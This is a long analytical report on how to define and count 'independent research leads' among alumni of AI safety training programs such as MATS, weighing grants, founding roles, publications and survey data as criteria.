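# Who counts as an independent research lead in AI safety: definitions and their effect on how training programs compare

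## What is an independent research lead, and why does the definition matter?

An independent research lead is a researcher who chooses the problems and approach for a line of work and is responsible for it, alone or with others. People often say that AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, is short of such researchers and that training programs exist partly to produce them. There is no agreed rule for identifying a lead, so a program that reports how many it has trained has to pick a rule, and the total depends heavily on that choice.

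Training programs in AI safety are usually fellowships of a few months in which participants carry out a research project under an established researcher, called a mentor. One of the largest is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). By August 2026, MATS had supported more than 630 researchers, who had coauthored over 215 papers and founded organizations such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Other programs include SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), collected the projects and mentor streams that all four programs had listed publicly, and treated each project as evidence of a senior researcher's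 agenda. Most participants do start by joining a research direction that someone else has chosen, so finishing a program is little evidence of whether they can choose one themselves.

### The shortage behind the question

Much of the recent evidence for a shortage comes from 23 interviews that John Teichman conducted in the last quarter of 2025 for MATS Research, which runs the MATS training program. He spoke to hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety organizations, think tanks, funding bodies and government organizations. MATS Research chose the organizations based on its own understanding of the field, focused on technical work, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It also trains the kind of people it reports are scarce. The interviews are good evidence of what employers complain about but much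 weaker evidence of the size of the shortage.

The main complaint was a shortage of supervision. Many talented junior researchers want to enter the field, but a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of them well, and more funding does not change that quickly. Organizations respond by hiring people who need almost no supervision, typically experienced researchers who can set an agenda and work on their own from the first day. Juniors then struggle to get the experience they need to become supervisors. If this is right, an additional lead eases the shortage both by needing little supervision and by being able to supervise others, so it matters how many graduates become leads and not only how many find jobs.

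The interviewees' demand for staff suggests something different, though. MATS Research described it using three types of contributor from an earlier round of interviews, reported in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) by yams (an online pseudonym), Jones and colleagues. That paper drew on 31 conversations of 30 minutes to two hours with researchers, organization leaders, funders and policy experts. It defines connectors as conceptual thinkers who link theory with experiment and open new directions. Its examples include Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. Iterators are strong experimenters who test and revise in fast cycles, usually within an existing direction. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects and by communicating.

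In 2024 the safety teams of the large AI companies wanted Iterators most, and so did the smallest technical organizations. Organizations of 10 to 30 people most wanted Amplifiers. Hardly anyone was looking for Connectors, because a small organization typically forms around one Connector's ideas and has little use for a second. Late in 2025 technical employers still preferred Iterators, but MATS Research judged that training people who set agendas may have higher expected value for the field as a whole. Most of the technical organizations in its sample expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experimental work. Anthropic made a similar point in the autumn of 2026 when it invited senior people from other technical fields to apply for a research residency, saying that framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing increasingly matter most in AI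 research.

These two findings conflict less than they seem to. Employers advertise vacancies to fill gaps in existing teams, so vacancies don't measure the need for people who would start new ones. A commenter on the 2024 report made this objection, likening asking an organization how many Connectors it needs to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. The report's team replied that it had deliberately said little about the talent needed to found new organizations. Weak demand for Connectors in 2024 is therefore poor evidence that the field had enough of them.

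There are reasons to doubt that leadership is the main constraint. yams and colleagues began their project to check this claim and found it only partly accurate. It held mostly for mid-sized organizations that wanted more management capacity, and even there soft skills often mattered more than original ideas. In spring 2026, Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that support newcomers to AI safety, argued from conversations with about 30 senior leaders that the field lacks routes into generalist work. They think ambitious juniors take research fellowships because these are the recognizable path, even when research does not suit them. A program that trains Iterators or managers could do a lot of good and still score badly on any count of leads.

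The types already in use describe a person's strengths, while leading is something a person does in a particular position, so "Connector" can't serve as another word for "lead". The 2024 report's central example of an Iterator is Ethan Perez, who heads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and is a research lead by any reasonable standard. An inexperienced Connector may have an ambitious theory but not be responsible for any project. An Amplifier may run a team day to day while somebody with better research judgment decides what the team studies.

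### Four meanings of "independent"

Some of the confusion about leads arises because people use "independent" to mean at least four different things. Che and Gong (2026), in *Independent researchers in east Asian surgical research*, found the same problem in medicine. They separate a researcher's institutional affiliation, employment and access to funding from intellectual autonomy, which they define as the freedom to frame questions, choose methods and publish findings, including unwelcome ones. They treat autonomy as the defining feature of independence and the rest as administrative conditions that should support it.

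In AI safety, an "independent researcher" is usually someone without an employer who lives on grants or savings. This definition describes a person's employment but gives very little information about who picks the research question. The funders yams and colleagues interviewed in 2024 wanted such researchers to propose work on a few established directions and were wary of many speculative new agendas. So a person can have no boss and still spend a year on someone else's research agenda.

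Another meaning of independence is having one's own funding, and for a long time this was close to the official definition in American biomedicine. A scientist became independent by getting a tenure-track post and a first R01, the main US National Institutes of Health grant for individual investigators. The US National Research Council's report *Bridges to Independence* (2005) called this definition outdated. By then, researchers with a PhD received their first such grant at a median age of 42, and many scientists worked in large teams or without a laboratory of their own.

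Universities and grant panels also use "independent" to mean distant from a former supervisor. van den Besselaar and Sandström (2019), in *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data*, expect an independent early-career researcher to move on to topics outside the supervisor's agenda and build a separate network of coauthors. This definition is closer to whether researchers choose their own problems, but it only compares them with their former supervisor. A researcher who leaves a mentor's topic to carry out a new employer's plan is no freer to choose problems, while one who stays close to the topic may have considered the alternatives and decided it is the most important.

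The remaining meaning, directing one's own research, is the one that matters for a research lead. The National Research Council defined an independent investigator as someone with independence of thought, meaning the freedom to define the problem "and/or to choose or develop the best strategies and approaches" to it. Such a person may work alone, head a group or belong to a consortium in which each member brings different expertise. The Council also said that an independent investigator need not have separate funding.

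That definition says "and/or", but van den Besselaar and Sandström restate it with "and", which is a stricter test. Participants in Anthropic's residency, for example, work on problems that the company's researchers have outlined. A resident who devised the whole method for solving one of them would count as independent under "and/or" but not under "and". A research lead meets the stricter test by choosing both the problem and the approach, and is also responsible for how the work goes.

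That addition keeps the category from becoming very wide. *Becoming Biomedical Faculty* traced how 40 people who had succeeded in pursuing academic careers developed independence during their training. It defined research independence as the skill, opportunity and desire to design and carry out original projects and to control one's own time. Thirty-seven showed high independence as doctoral students or postdocs, 23 of them already in graduate school. These were unusually successful trainees, so the share would presumably be lower in a typical cohort. Still, a student can design a good experiment years before being made responsible for a line of research. The participants also reported that the head of the laboratory could encourage or block their independence, so a person's record partly reflects where they trained.

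### From a definition to a rule

A CV does not show whether someone was free to choose their research problem, so an assessor who wants to count leads needs an operational definition. This is a rule stating which observable facts make a person count, so that two assessors can apply it to the same record. The rule also needs a threshold, such as a minimum grant size, and an observation window, which is the period after the program within which the outcome has to occur.

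The European Research Council, which funds research across the European Union, has used a simple rule for its Starting Grants. Applicants show independence by having one or a few publications without their former PhD supervisor as a coauthor. Anyone can check this against a publication list, but applicants can easily satisfy the rule without being independent. Van den Besselaar and Sandström found that some of the papers applicants listed without their supervisor had a co-supervisor as a coauthor.

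Having no rule also causes problems. The same authors cite research in which evaluators often regarded women as dependent on their supervisors and more often regarded men as independent, even when the men had continued their supervisors' work. An explicit rule at least makes such differences in treatment visible.

Any operational definition can go wrong in two ways. A false inclusion is a person who meets the rule and does not lead research. A false exclusion is a person who leads research and does not meet the rule. The number of leads that a program reports is then

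reported leads = actual leads − false exclusions + false inclusions.

Errors in identifying leads can cancel out and stay hidden. Suppose a program has 100 alumni, of whom 10 are leads, and an assessor's rule misses four of the 10 and wrongly adds four others. The assessor reports 10 leads and a rate of 10 percent, and both figures are correct even though four of the 10 names are wrong. Suppose a second program of the same size also has 10 leads, but most of them work inside companies, where the same rule identifies few leads. If the assessor misses eight and wrongly adds one, the second program gets a count of three. It appears to be less than a third as productive as the first, although both produced the same number of leads. When comparing programs, the size of the error matters less than whether it affects all of them equally.

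Five criteria are the obvious candidates for such a rule:

- Grant: the person is the principal investigator, the one named as scientifically responsible, on a research grant.
- Position: the person founded an organization or heads a research team.
- Supervision: the person supervises the research of junior colleagues.
- Authorship: the person wrote work that sets out a research agenda, meaning a stated set of problems and methods that guides several projects.
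- Adoption: people who neither wrote the agenda nor report to its author work on it.

Each of the five criteria is a plausible sign of leadership, but a researcher can lead without meeting any of them. For example, someone who finished a training program three years ago might now work at an AI company. She notices that the company's tests miss a certain kind of failure, persuades her managers that it is worth studying, designs the experiments, abandons one method when it stops working and answers for the results. The company funds the work itself, so she has no grant. Two engineers help her for part of their time but report to someone else. The findings stay internal, so she has no published agenda, and nobody outside can tell if another team in the company takes up her approach. She meets none of the five criteria, yet she is independent even on the strict reading of the National Research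 Council's definition, because she defines the problem and chooses the approach.

A former classmate of hers has a small grant in his own name and uses it to run a series of experiments that his old mentor planned. He has met the grant criterion since he was awarded the grant.

Her situation is probably not rare. When MATS announced a 6-to-24-month residency for experienced researchers in August 2026, it said that many of its strongest candidates have done their best work in confidence, without publishing it, or outside traditional research roles. The employers in the 2025 interviews gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a recommendation from a respected colleague, than to credentials or even publications. That kind of evidence could identify the researcher at the company, but it is private and hard to collect consistently for hundreds of alumni.

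Some organizations told MATS Research that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. If mentors who see a participant every week can't reliably tell by the end of a program, a count of independent research leads has to be based on what alumni do in the years afterwards.

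## What do training programs count at present?

Training programs mostly report how many of their alumni work in AI safety and how many have published. No major program appears to publish a count of research leads. MATS comes closest, stating that about 10 percent of its alumni have co-founded an organization or research team, but this relates to only one of the five criteria.

### How programs report results

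In 2026 an evaluation specialist with no ties to the programs audited what 17 of them, including MATS, SPAR, PIBBSS, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows program, publish about their results. The auditor used AI to find and extract the figures, then checked each one against the live web page. None of the 17 had specified its outcome measures before a cohort began. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Several organizations gave different figures for the same outcome in different places, which the auditor attributed to updating rather than bad faith.

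A program that defines "lead" after seeing its results can pick whichever definition gives the highest count, even without meaning to, so it is important to choose the definition in advance.

The audit covers only what programs make public. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times and never shared the results. Someone may therefore have already counted leads in private. The audit also prompted ML4Good, a training program outside the 17, to publish an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good included a response rate and had decided on its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before the cohorts ran.

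The auditor proposed that programs check whether applicants were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publication as a secondary outcome. Programs that did this would have much better employment figures but still would not know how many leads they had trained.

### Jobs in the field

Employment is the most common headline figure. MATS's 2026 web page *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports that 75 percent of alumni work in the field. Constellation, which runs the Astra fellowship, says over 80 percent of the fellowship's first cohort are in full-time AI safety roles. LASR Labs has claimed 90 percent in its recruitment posts. For a course aimed at a broader group, BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports 123 graduates working roughly full-time on AI safety, or 37 percent of the cohort, up from 18 when the course began.

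A junior engineer and the head of a research team count the same in these shares, so the shares can't show how many people meet any of the five criteria. They do give a rough upper limit on the number of leads, since someone who has left the field is not leading research in it.

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the widest comparison across programs, with data on 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships. Clay found them through LinkedIn, so the dataset leaves out anyone who did not list the fellowship there, and Clay estimates that it falls well short of including all alumni.

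| Program | People in the dataset | Of whom attended another fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 45 |
| GovAI | 118 | 24 |
| ERA | 84 | 25 |
| Pivotal | 67 | 17 |
| Talos | 62 | 20 |
| Apart | 52 | 11 |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 8 |
| Tarbell | 21 | 1 |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 |
| All nine | 647 | 139 |

The nine program totals add up to 665, presumably counting some people twice. More than a fifth of the people in the dataset attended at least one other fellowship. If one of them becomes a lead, two programs can both count that person, and the programs' counts will then add up to more leads than there are. Talos and Tarbell focus more on placing people in jobs than on research, so a low count of leads would be a poor measure of how well they do their work.

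Clay roughly estimates that 80 percent of these alumni still work in AI safety, based on data extracted with AI tools and subjective judgment about each person. When a commenter asked how Clay had defined working in AI safety, Clay said there was no formal definition and described the process as "eyeballing it a bit". It would be harder to tell from the same LinkedIn profiles whether someone leads research. But job titles would identify many founders and team heads, so the dataset could be a starting point for applying the position criterion.

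### Alumni who research "independently"

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46 percent. Of these, 49 percent were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29 percent, about 21 people, were "conducting alignment research independently". The second figure could be mistaken for a count of research leads.

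MATS offered "independently" as an alternative to working or interning, so the word refers to employment, and the second group is not a count of leads. Among the answers MATS quotes, one alumnus was co-founding a company, and another was focused on research, building a team at their own organization and mentoring. These two show some of the clearest signs of leadership in the survey, and both probably fell into the 49 percent.

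For some alumni, independent research seems to be what they do until they find a job. MATS followed up with scholars from its spring 2024 extension, which funds participants to continue their projects after the main program. Within five months of finishing, 33 percent were doing independent research and 17 percent had not found employment. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding. One scholar had co-founded an organization. If independent researchers counted as leads, a third of this group would have become leads within five months, many of them perhaps because they had not been hired.

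The response rate would be a problem even if the question had been perfect. The survey got 72 replies, a response rate of 46 percent, so about 85 of roughly 157 alumni did not answer. If the 21 independent researchers were the only leads among the respondents, the share of leads among all alumni could be anywhere from 13 percent (21/157), if none of the others was a lead, to 68 percent (106/157), if all the nonrespondents were. The true figure would presumably be near the bottom of that range, but the survey can't confirm that. An assessor who looked up each person's position would avoid much of the problem. MATS said in answer to a reader's question that it was doing this for alumni's employers, since the information is usually public.

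### Funding and papers

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. It received 123 replies and analyzed the 106 from people whose latest cohort was the fourth or later. Cohort numbers ending in .1 appear to refer to the extension.

| Latest cohort | Respondents | Any publication since MATS | Paper at a top conference | Funding since MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 70% | 30% | 90% |
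| 5.0 | 6 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 5.1 | 4 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 6.0 | 11 | 64% | 36% | 45% |
| 6.1 | 12 | 83% | 50% | 83% |
| 7.0 | 10 | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 7.1 | 20 | 75% | 30% | 30% |
| 8.0 | 15 | 40% | 13% | 20% |
| 8.1 | 18 | 33% | 22% | 22% |

In total, about 49 of the 106 had received funding and about 68 had published. The figures for recent cohorts are low at least partly because the eighth program ran in summer 2025 and its participants had barely finished when MATS surveyed them. Engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, which biases the rates upward, but MATS treated a missing answer as a "no", which biases them downward. Some cohorts are also very small, such as cohort 5.1, whose 100 percent funding rate is based on four people.

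Funding is the only one of these measures that could help show who meets the grant criterion, and it is weak evidence. MATS recorded whether a person had received funding, but not the amount or the person's role in the grant. An award to run a new line of research and a few months of living costs would both count as a "yes".

Publication rates have a similar weakness as evidence for the authorship criterion. In the 2024 survey, 68 percent of respondents had published alignment research, but the most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. Anthropic reports that over 65 percent of the more than 200 participants in its Fellows program since early 2025 have published work from their fellowship. When it announced the program, Anthropic set the more demanding target that every fellow produce a paper as first or joint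 first author. Even meeting that target would be poor evidence that fellows have their own research agendas, because a first author may have done most of the work on a question someone else thought of. Anthropic's mentors pitch the project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with them.

MATS also reports more than 19,000 citations across over 220 papers, and an h-index of 59, which means 59 of the papers have at least 59 citations each. A program's total is little help in judging individual alumni. For example, one paper that MATS features, on language models' tendency to agree with their users, has 19 authors, and MATS credits one of them, Meg Tong, as its fellow. Every citation of that paper presumably counts toward the program's total.

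A list on the same page is more relevant. It names a dozen research agendas that fellows "helped develop", but does not distinguish fellows who set out an agenda from fellows who contributed to a mentor's. One entry is conditioning predictive models, which concerns how to safely use models that predict text. The fellow Johannes Treutlein coauthored the main paper, but MATS describes his mentor, Evan Hubinger, as a lead author. Another entry is developmental interpretability, the study of how a model's internal structure forms during training. That agenda came out of conferences that the fellow Jesse Hoogland helped organize, and he now directs Timaeus, an organization that works on it. Hoogland is a much stronger candidate for a research lead than Treutlein, but the list presents both agendas in the same way.

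### Founders and other leading roles

MATS has not used its 10 percent figure for founders consistently. In the call for applications to its ninth program, it reported that 10 percent of alumni who had graduated before 2025 had co-founded "active" start-ups in AI safety or security. In January, MATS (2026) repeated the figure without either restriction, as the share of alumni who had co-founded organizations or research teams, and counted more than 30 of these initiatives. MATS had supported over 500 people by then, so 10 percent of them all would be about 50 founders, and 10 percent of those who graduated before 2025 would be fewer. Without a list of names, no one outside MATS can tell which number is right, or how many of the founders direct research.

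The 10 percent founding figure also excludes alumni who took over an existing team. Joseph Bloom, a former fellow, is Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. MATS profiles him on its website, but he would count toward the figure only if he had also co-founded something.

MATS's other evidence on founders is less complete. Its 2024 survey had an open question about further outcomes, with founding an organization as one example. About a fifth of respondents answered, and several described starting research organizations, but MATS published only a selection of the answers and no total. In its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 program, MATS reported that mentors judged that 16 percent of the 56 scholars they evaluated, or about nine people, could found a new AI safety research organization. That is an opinion about ability, so it can't be counted as an outcome. Comparing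 the scholars the mentors identified with those who later founded organizations would show whether mentors can recognize future founders at the end of a program.

The results MATS considers its best are closer to leadership than those in its headline figures. In his reply to the audit, Kidd described the program's most valuable outputs as new nonprofit research organizations, placements in leading roles at safety organizations or teams, and research that defines the field. He estimated that these typically appear 6 to 18 months after the program. He gave no data for this, and he was arguing that a randomized trial would take too long to be useful, so the range is best treated as an experienced guess. If it is about right, the follow-up of the spring 2024 extension came too early to detect most leads. The 2024 survey of the first four programs was better timed, since even its most recent alumni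 had finished about half a year earlier.

### Which criteria the published figures could support

Four of the five criteria have a published figure somewhere near them, but an assessor would need more information in each case.

| Criterion | Nearest published figure | What an assessor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Share of alumni funded since the program (MATS) | Who held each grant, its size and who planned the work |
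| Position | Share who co-founded an organization or team (MATS) | Names, and alumni appointed to head existing teams |
| Supervision | None | Which alumni supervise research, and whose |
| Authorship | Share with a publication (MATS, Anthropic) | Which papers set out an agenda, and whose idea it was |
| Adoption | Citations and a list of agendas (MATS) | Who works on each agenda without having written it or reporting to its author |

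The gap in data on supervision would be one of the easier ones to fill. MATS could count the alumni who have returned as mentors by comparing its lists of past fellows and mentors, without a survey. One such alum is Nina Panickssery, who took part in MATS in the summer of 2023, joined Anthropic as a research scientist and has since mentored participants in both MATS and SPAR.

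## Does holding a grant as principal investigator make someone a lead?

Holding a research grant as principal investigator is fairly good evidence that someone leads research, but lacking one is very weak evidence that they don't. Biomedical funders can nearly equate grant holders with research leads because almost everyone who runs an academic laboratory needs grants. In AI safety, many likely leads draw a salary from a company or government and have no reason to apply, while many grant recipients are still learning the field.

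A grant has a date and is often listed publicly by the funder, so an assessor can check whether it falls within the observation window. It also means that people outside the training program have read the plan and decided to pay for it, and the money lets the holder hire staff or buy computing time. When van den Besselaar and Sandström interviewed members of European Research Council panels, being principal investigator on a grant came up as one sign of independence. They would still treat success with grants as a separate quality if reviewers only award grants because they already see signs of independence. That objection matters less for counting leads, because a grant that results from independence can still be a sign of it, provided most independent people go on to get one.

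### How biomedical science uses grants

The R01 grant is the traditional mark of independence in American biomedicine. In 2006 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched the K99/R00 Pathway to Independence Award to help postdoctoral researchers win their first R01 earlier in their careers. The K99 phase pays for up to two years of work under a mentor. The R00 phase provides up to three years of independent funding at a level similar to an R01, but only if the researcher has made good progress and found a tenure-track or equivalent post.

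*Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)* (Schmidt, Boulanger-Espeut et al., 2024) compared researchers who won the institute's award between the 2007 and 2017 fiscal years with two groups who did not. The first had applied in the same years and failed. The evaluators split this group by whether the review panel had discussed the application or set it aside after preliminary scoring. The second held F32 fellowships, which support postdocs but include no independent phase. Because F32 holders tend to apply two or three years earlier in their training, the evaluators used fellowships from 2005 to 2015. They checked NIH records through the end of the 2022 fiscal year.

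| Group | Applied for an NIH research project grant | Won an R01 or equivalent | Years from PhD to first R01 or equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| K99/R00 awardees | 89.8% | 65.6% | 10 |
| Unsuccessful applicants, discussed | 55.9% | 32.4% | 10 |
| Unsuccessful applicants, not discussed | 47.7% | 18.6% | 11 |
| F32 fellows | 38.1% | 20.7% | 10 |

Awardees were about twice as likely to win an R01 as the applicants who came closest to getting the award, though they didn't win it any sooner. The award probably helped, but the comparison can't show how much, because reviewers picked the awardees partly for their potential to build an independent research program, and many of them would have done well anyway. The 65.6 percent is also likely to rise. *Analysis of NIH K99/R00 awards and the career progression of awardees*, which covers all of the NIH, puts the time from the start of the R00 phase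 to a major NIH grant at between 4.6 and 7.4 years. Someone who won a K99 in 2017 and spent two years in the mentored phase would have had only about three years left before the evaluation ended.

Schmidt and colleagues treated applying for a research project grant as the sign that a person had become independent, because universities usually bar postdocs from applying as principal investigator. An application therefore shows that an institution has already given the person an independent post. This is a large part of why the criterion works in biomedicine, where the grant is partly a proxy for having such a post.

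The threshold matters a great deal even here. Among the same awardees, 90 percent count as independent if applying is enough, but only 66 percent do if they have to win an R01. Setting the threshold at the earlier award, the K99/R00, would be worse, because only 14.8 percent of the early-stage investigators who won R01-type grants from the National Cancer Institute in 2020 and 2021 had held one.

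An R01 also doesn't guarantee that the holder chose a new problem. Van den Besselaar and Sandström recount the National Research Council's worry that reviewers wanted so much preliminary evidence that new investigators continued their postdoctoral lines of work.

### Four kinds of award in AI safety

"Getting a grant" can mean at least four different things in AI safety, and only some of them have anything like a principal investigator.

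The first is a stipend for changing career. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is open to individuals in any country and at any career stage, and pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, self-study and time spent exploring careers. One listed example of a suitable applicant is a recent physics PhD who wants six months to work through a machine learning curriculum and try some projects in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The award is in the recipient's name, but there may be no research project to be responsible for.

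Other funders pay individuals for a particular project. For years the best-known source was the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, takes applications from individuals, new organizations and existing organizations with a new project, and expects most grants to be below $150,000. It will list grants in a public database unless it and the recipient agree to keep the work private.

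Grants to individuals are awkward for funders. In *Closing the LTFF*, a departing manager of the old fund wrote that they were among the grants that created the most legal complexity. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and reasoning, open until February 2026, allowed individuals to apply but held them to a higher standard than nonprofits. Rules like this give researchers a reason to apply through an organization, and then the grant record may not include their names.

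A grant to an organization may not identify who leads the funded work. Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) limits funding to recipients with US charitable status or an equivalent, such as universities and nonprofits. The AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists them by institution. Apollo Research, for example, is listed for building monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. An assessor would have to find out who directs that project or else credit the head of the organization, who may have little to do with it.

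The closest thing to an R01 is a grant to a university for a project under a named researcher. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, makes many grants of this sort, usually of £50,000 to £1 million. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that the lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host organization for the length of the grant. The funding agreement is with the host, which receives the money. The agreement ends if the applicant moves to another university. Independent researchers can apply too, but the fund usually pairs them with an organization that manages the grant.

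The fund made 60 awards from over 800 applications in its first round, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The awards totalled about £27 million, an average of around £450,000, which is more than ten times the average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. MATS's alumni survey would record a grant from either fund simply as funding.

Even with a named grant, it can be unclear whom to credit. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project led by John Duchi that also involves professors Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari. That grant would have one lead under a strict rule and three under a looser one.

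### Leads who never need a grant

The criterion's biggest failing is that it leaves out people whose employers already pay for their research. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, for example, OpenAI says it invests heavily in its own safety research and gives the Alignment Project $7.5 million for work outside the leading AI companies. A researcher who sets the direction of a safety team at OpenAI gets staff and computing power through the company's budget and has little reason to compete for that money.

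Governments also employ such people. The AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, according to the Alignment Project's website. Joseph Bloom, a MATS alumnus, heads the institute's work on model transparency. The institute's researchers help shortlisted applicants to the Alignment Project improve their proposals, so a lead there is more likely to advise on a grant than to hold one.

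Biomedicine has the same gap on a smaller scale. About 10 percent of the K99/R00 awardees never applied for an NIH research project grant, typically because they had gone into industry, moved to an institution abroad or failed to find an independent academic post. Some in the first two groups may well be leading research. But the award selects people who want academic careers in the United States, so understandably few of them are missing from the grant records. A typical AI safety program doesn't select for this, and the share of its leads who are missing could be much higher, though nobody has published the figures needed to check.

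Counting only grant holders can also miss company founders. The Alignment Project, for example, offers venture capital to for-profit applicants and grants to universities and nonprofits. An alumnus who raises money from investors to pursue a research idea controls a budget and answers for the results, but holds no grant.

### Grants to people who are still learning

The main people this criterion wrongly includes are those whose grants fund supervised study. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when Coefficient Giving awarded her a career transition grant for a master's degree in machine learning at University College London. She then took an internship, coauthored a widely used test of how well AI models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, and joined the AI Security Institute, where she now looks for signs of misalignment in leading models. If any award counts, she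 qualified as a lead before she started her degree. Her current work wouldn't count even if it amounts to leading research, because the institute pays her salary.

The date of a grant can be misleading even when the grant pays for research. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022 to do safety research alongside his PhD. He took part in MATS in early 2023 and started Apollo afterwards, according to a career history published by Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. Dating his independence from the grant would place it before MATS, the program that is supposed to have helped him become independent. An assessor who counts only grants won after MATS would avoid that mistake, but would then need other evidence to count him as a lead.

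### Would a stricter rule solve the problem?

The assessor could try to avoid these problems with a stricter rule that sets a minimum grant size and requires the person to be the named principal investigator on a research project.

This would remove most of the stipends, although the minimum size helps less than one might expect. Funding for several years of graduate study can cost more than a short research project. A high minimum would also exclude some people just as they begin to lead, since EA Funds reports that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a new organization's pilot runs at all. A better test is what the grant pays for. The Alignment Project, for example, does not cover training costs and is less likely to approve applicants who have no evidence of delivering work in the field, so its grant holders are very unlikely to be beginners on study stipends.

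Requiring a lead to be a named investigator can misidentify who led the work. PhD students can't be lead applicants to the Alignment Project unless the university employs them. If a shortlisted proposal has a student in that role, the fund tells the team to replace the student with an employed member. Suppose a student returns from a training program with a new idea, writes the proposal and runs the project, and a supervisor signs as lead applicant. The rule would miss the student and might wrongly credit the supervisor. The application form doesn't necessarily identify who had the idea either. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks for the person responsible for the application, who must have authority to begin the process for the organization but need not be the person whose idea it was.

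A stricter rule also does nothing for leads on a salary, and it can make comparisons between programs worse. The number of leads that an assessor reports under this criterion is

reported leads = (L − S) × h + F,

where L is the actual number of leads, S is the number whose employers fund their work, h is the share of the remaining leads who hold a qualifying grant, and F is the number of people wrongly included. For simplicity, this assumes that nobody in the salaried group holds a grant. Raising the threshold reduces h and F but leaves S exactly as it was.

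Two imaginary programs have each produced 10 leads. Program A's leads mostly work in companies, while program B's mostly work in universities and nonprofits. Each program also has 15 alumni on career stipends who are not leads.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual leads | 10 | 10 |
| Leads whose employers fund their work | 8 | 2 |
| Other leads, all with an award of some kind | 2 | 8 |
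| Of these, named investigators on a large research grant | 1 | 4 |
| Alumni on career stipends who are not leads | 15 | 15 |
| Count if any award qualifies | 17 | 23 |
| Count if only large, named research grants qualify | 1 | 4 |

The loose rule gives totals that are far too high, but it makes the two programs look fairly similar. The strict rule counts only people who are leads, but it makes program B appear four times as productive as program A. Under the loose rule, stipends hid the difference in where the programs' leads work. The strict rule is better for listing people who are almost certainly leads, but it is a bad way to rank these two programs.

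### Which programs do well under this criterion

Programs whose alumni go into universities, grant-funded nonprofits or independent research will do best, because leads there need outside money. A program that recruits established academics also has an advantage, because its participants may already hold posts that let them apply as principal investigator. Many of them will also have won grants before joining, so a fair count would include only grants won afterward. Programs that send their strongest alumni to AI companies or government institutes will do badly. A company's own fellowship, such as Anthropic's, would probably do worst if its best fellows stayed on as staff.

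Closeness to funders may help too. If the money participants receive during MATS's extension counted as a grant, MATS could add to its own total by extending more people. Coefficient Giving's grants are a less clear case. It funds individuals who want to enter the field, and Asya names MATS and BlueDot Impact among the biggest grantees of its capacity-building team. In May 2026 it began a period of several weeks in which it evaluated career funding applications jointly with BlueDot, while keeping the final decision. There is no evidence that it favors alumni of the programs it supports, but a grant from a program's main backer is weaker outside confirmation than one from a funder with no stake in the program.

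The year a cohort finishes also affects how many of its alumni count as leads. When the Alignment Project announced its first awards, it said that applications for another round would open in summer 2026. It now says on its website that a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, although the AI Security Institute expects to offer other academic grants. Alumni who were ready in 2025 could apply for up to £1 million, but those a year behind them could not, so the earlier cohort could end up with more people counted as leads even if the two were equally good.

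## Does founding an organization or heading a team make someone a lead?

Founding a research organization is good evidence that someone leads research. But AI safety founders also set up training programs, advocacy groups and software companies, and many of them direct no research. Heading a team is a more useful sign for people inside companies and governments, who rarely hold grants and almost never founded their employer. However, it is seldom clear from a job title who decides what a team studies.

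MATS sometimes combines founding an organization and founding a team in its 10 percent figure for founders, as when Kidd told donors about alumni who had founded "AI safety orgs or teams". Starting a team inside a large company is very different from starting an organization, and an assessor would need different records to identify each, so it is better to have a separate rule for each.

### How many founders does Apollo Research have?

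Apollo Research is the best-known organization to come out of a training program. Marius Hobbhahn took part in MATS in the winter of 2022–23, mentored by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and launched Apollo in May 2023. In *Marius Hobbhahn*, his profile on the MATS website, he says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that the program let them get acquainted and follow each other's research before committing to anything.

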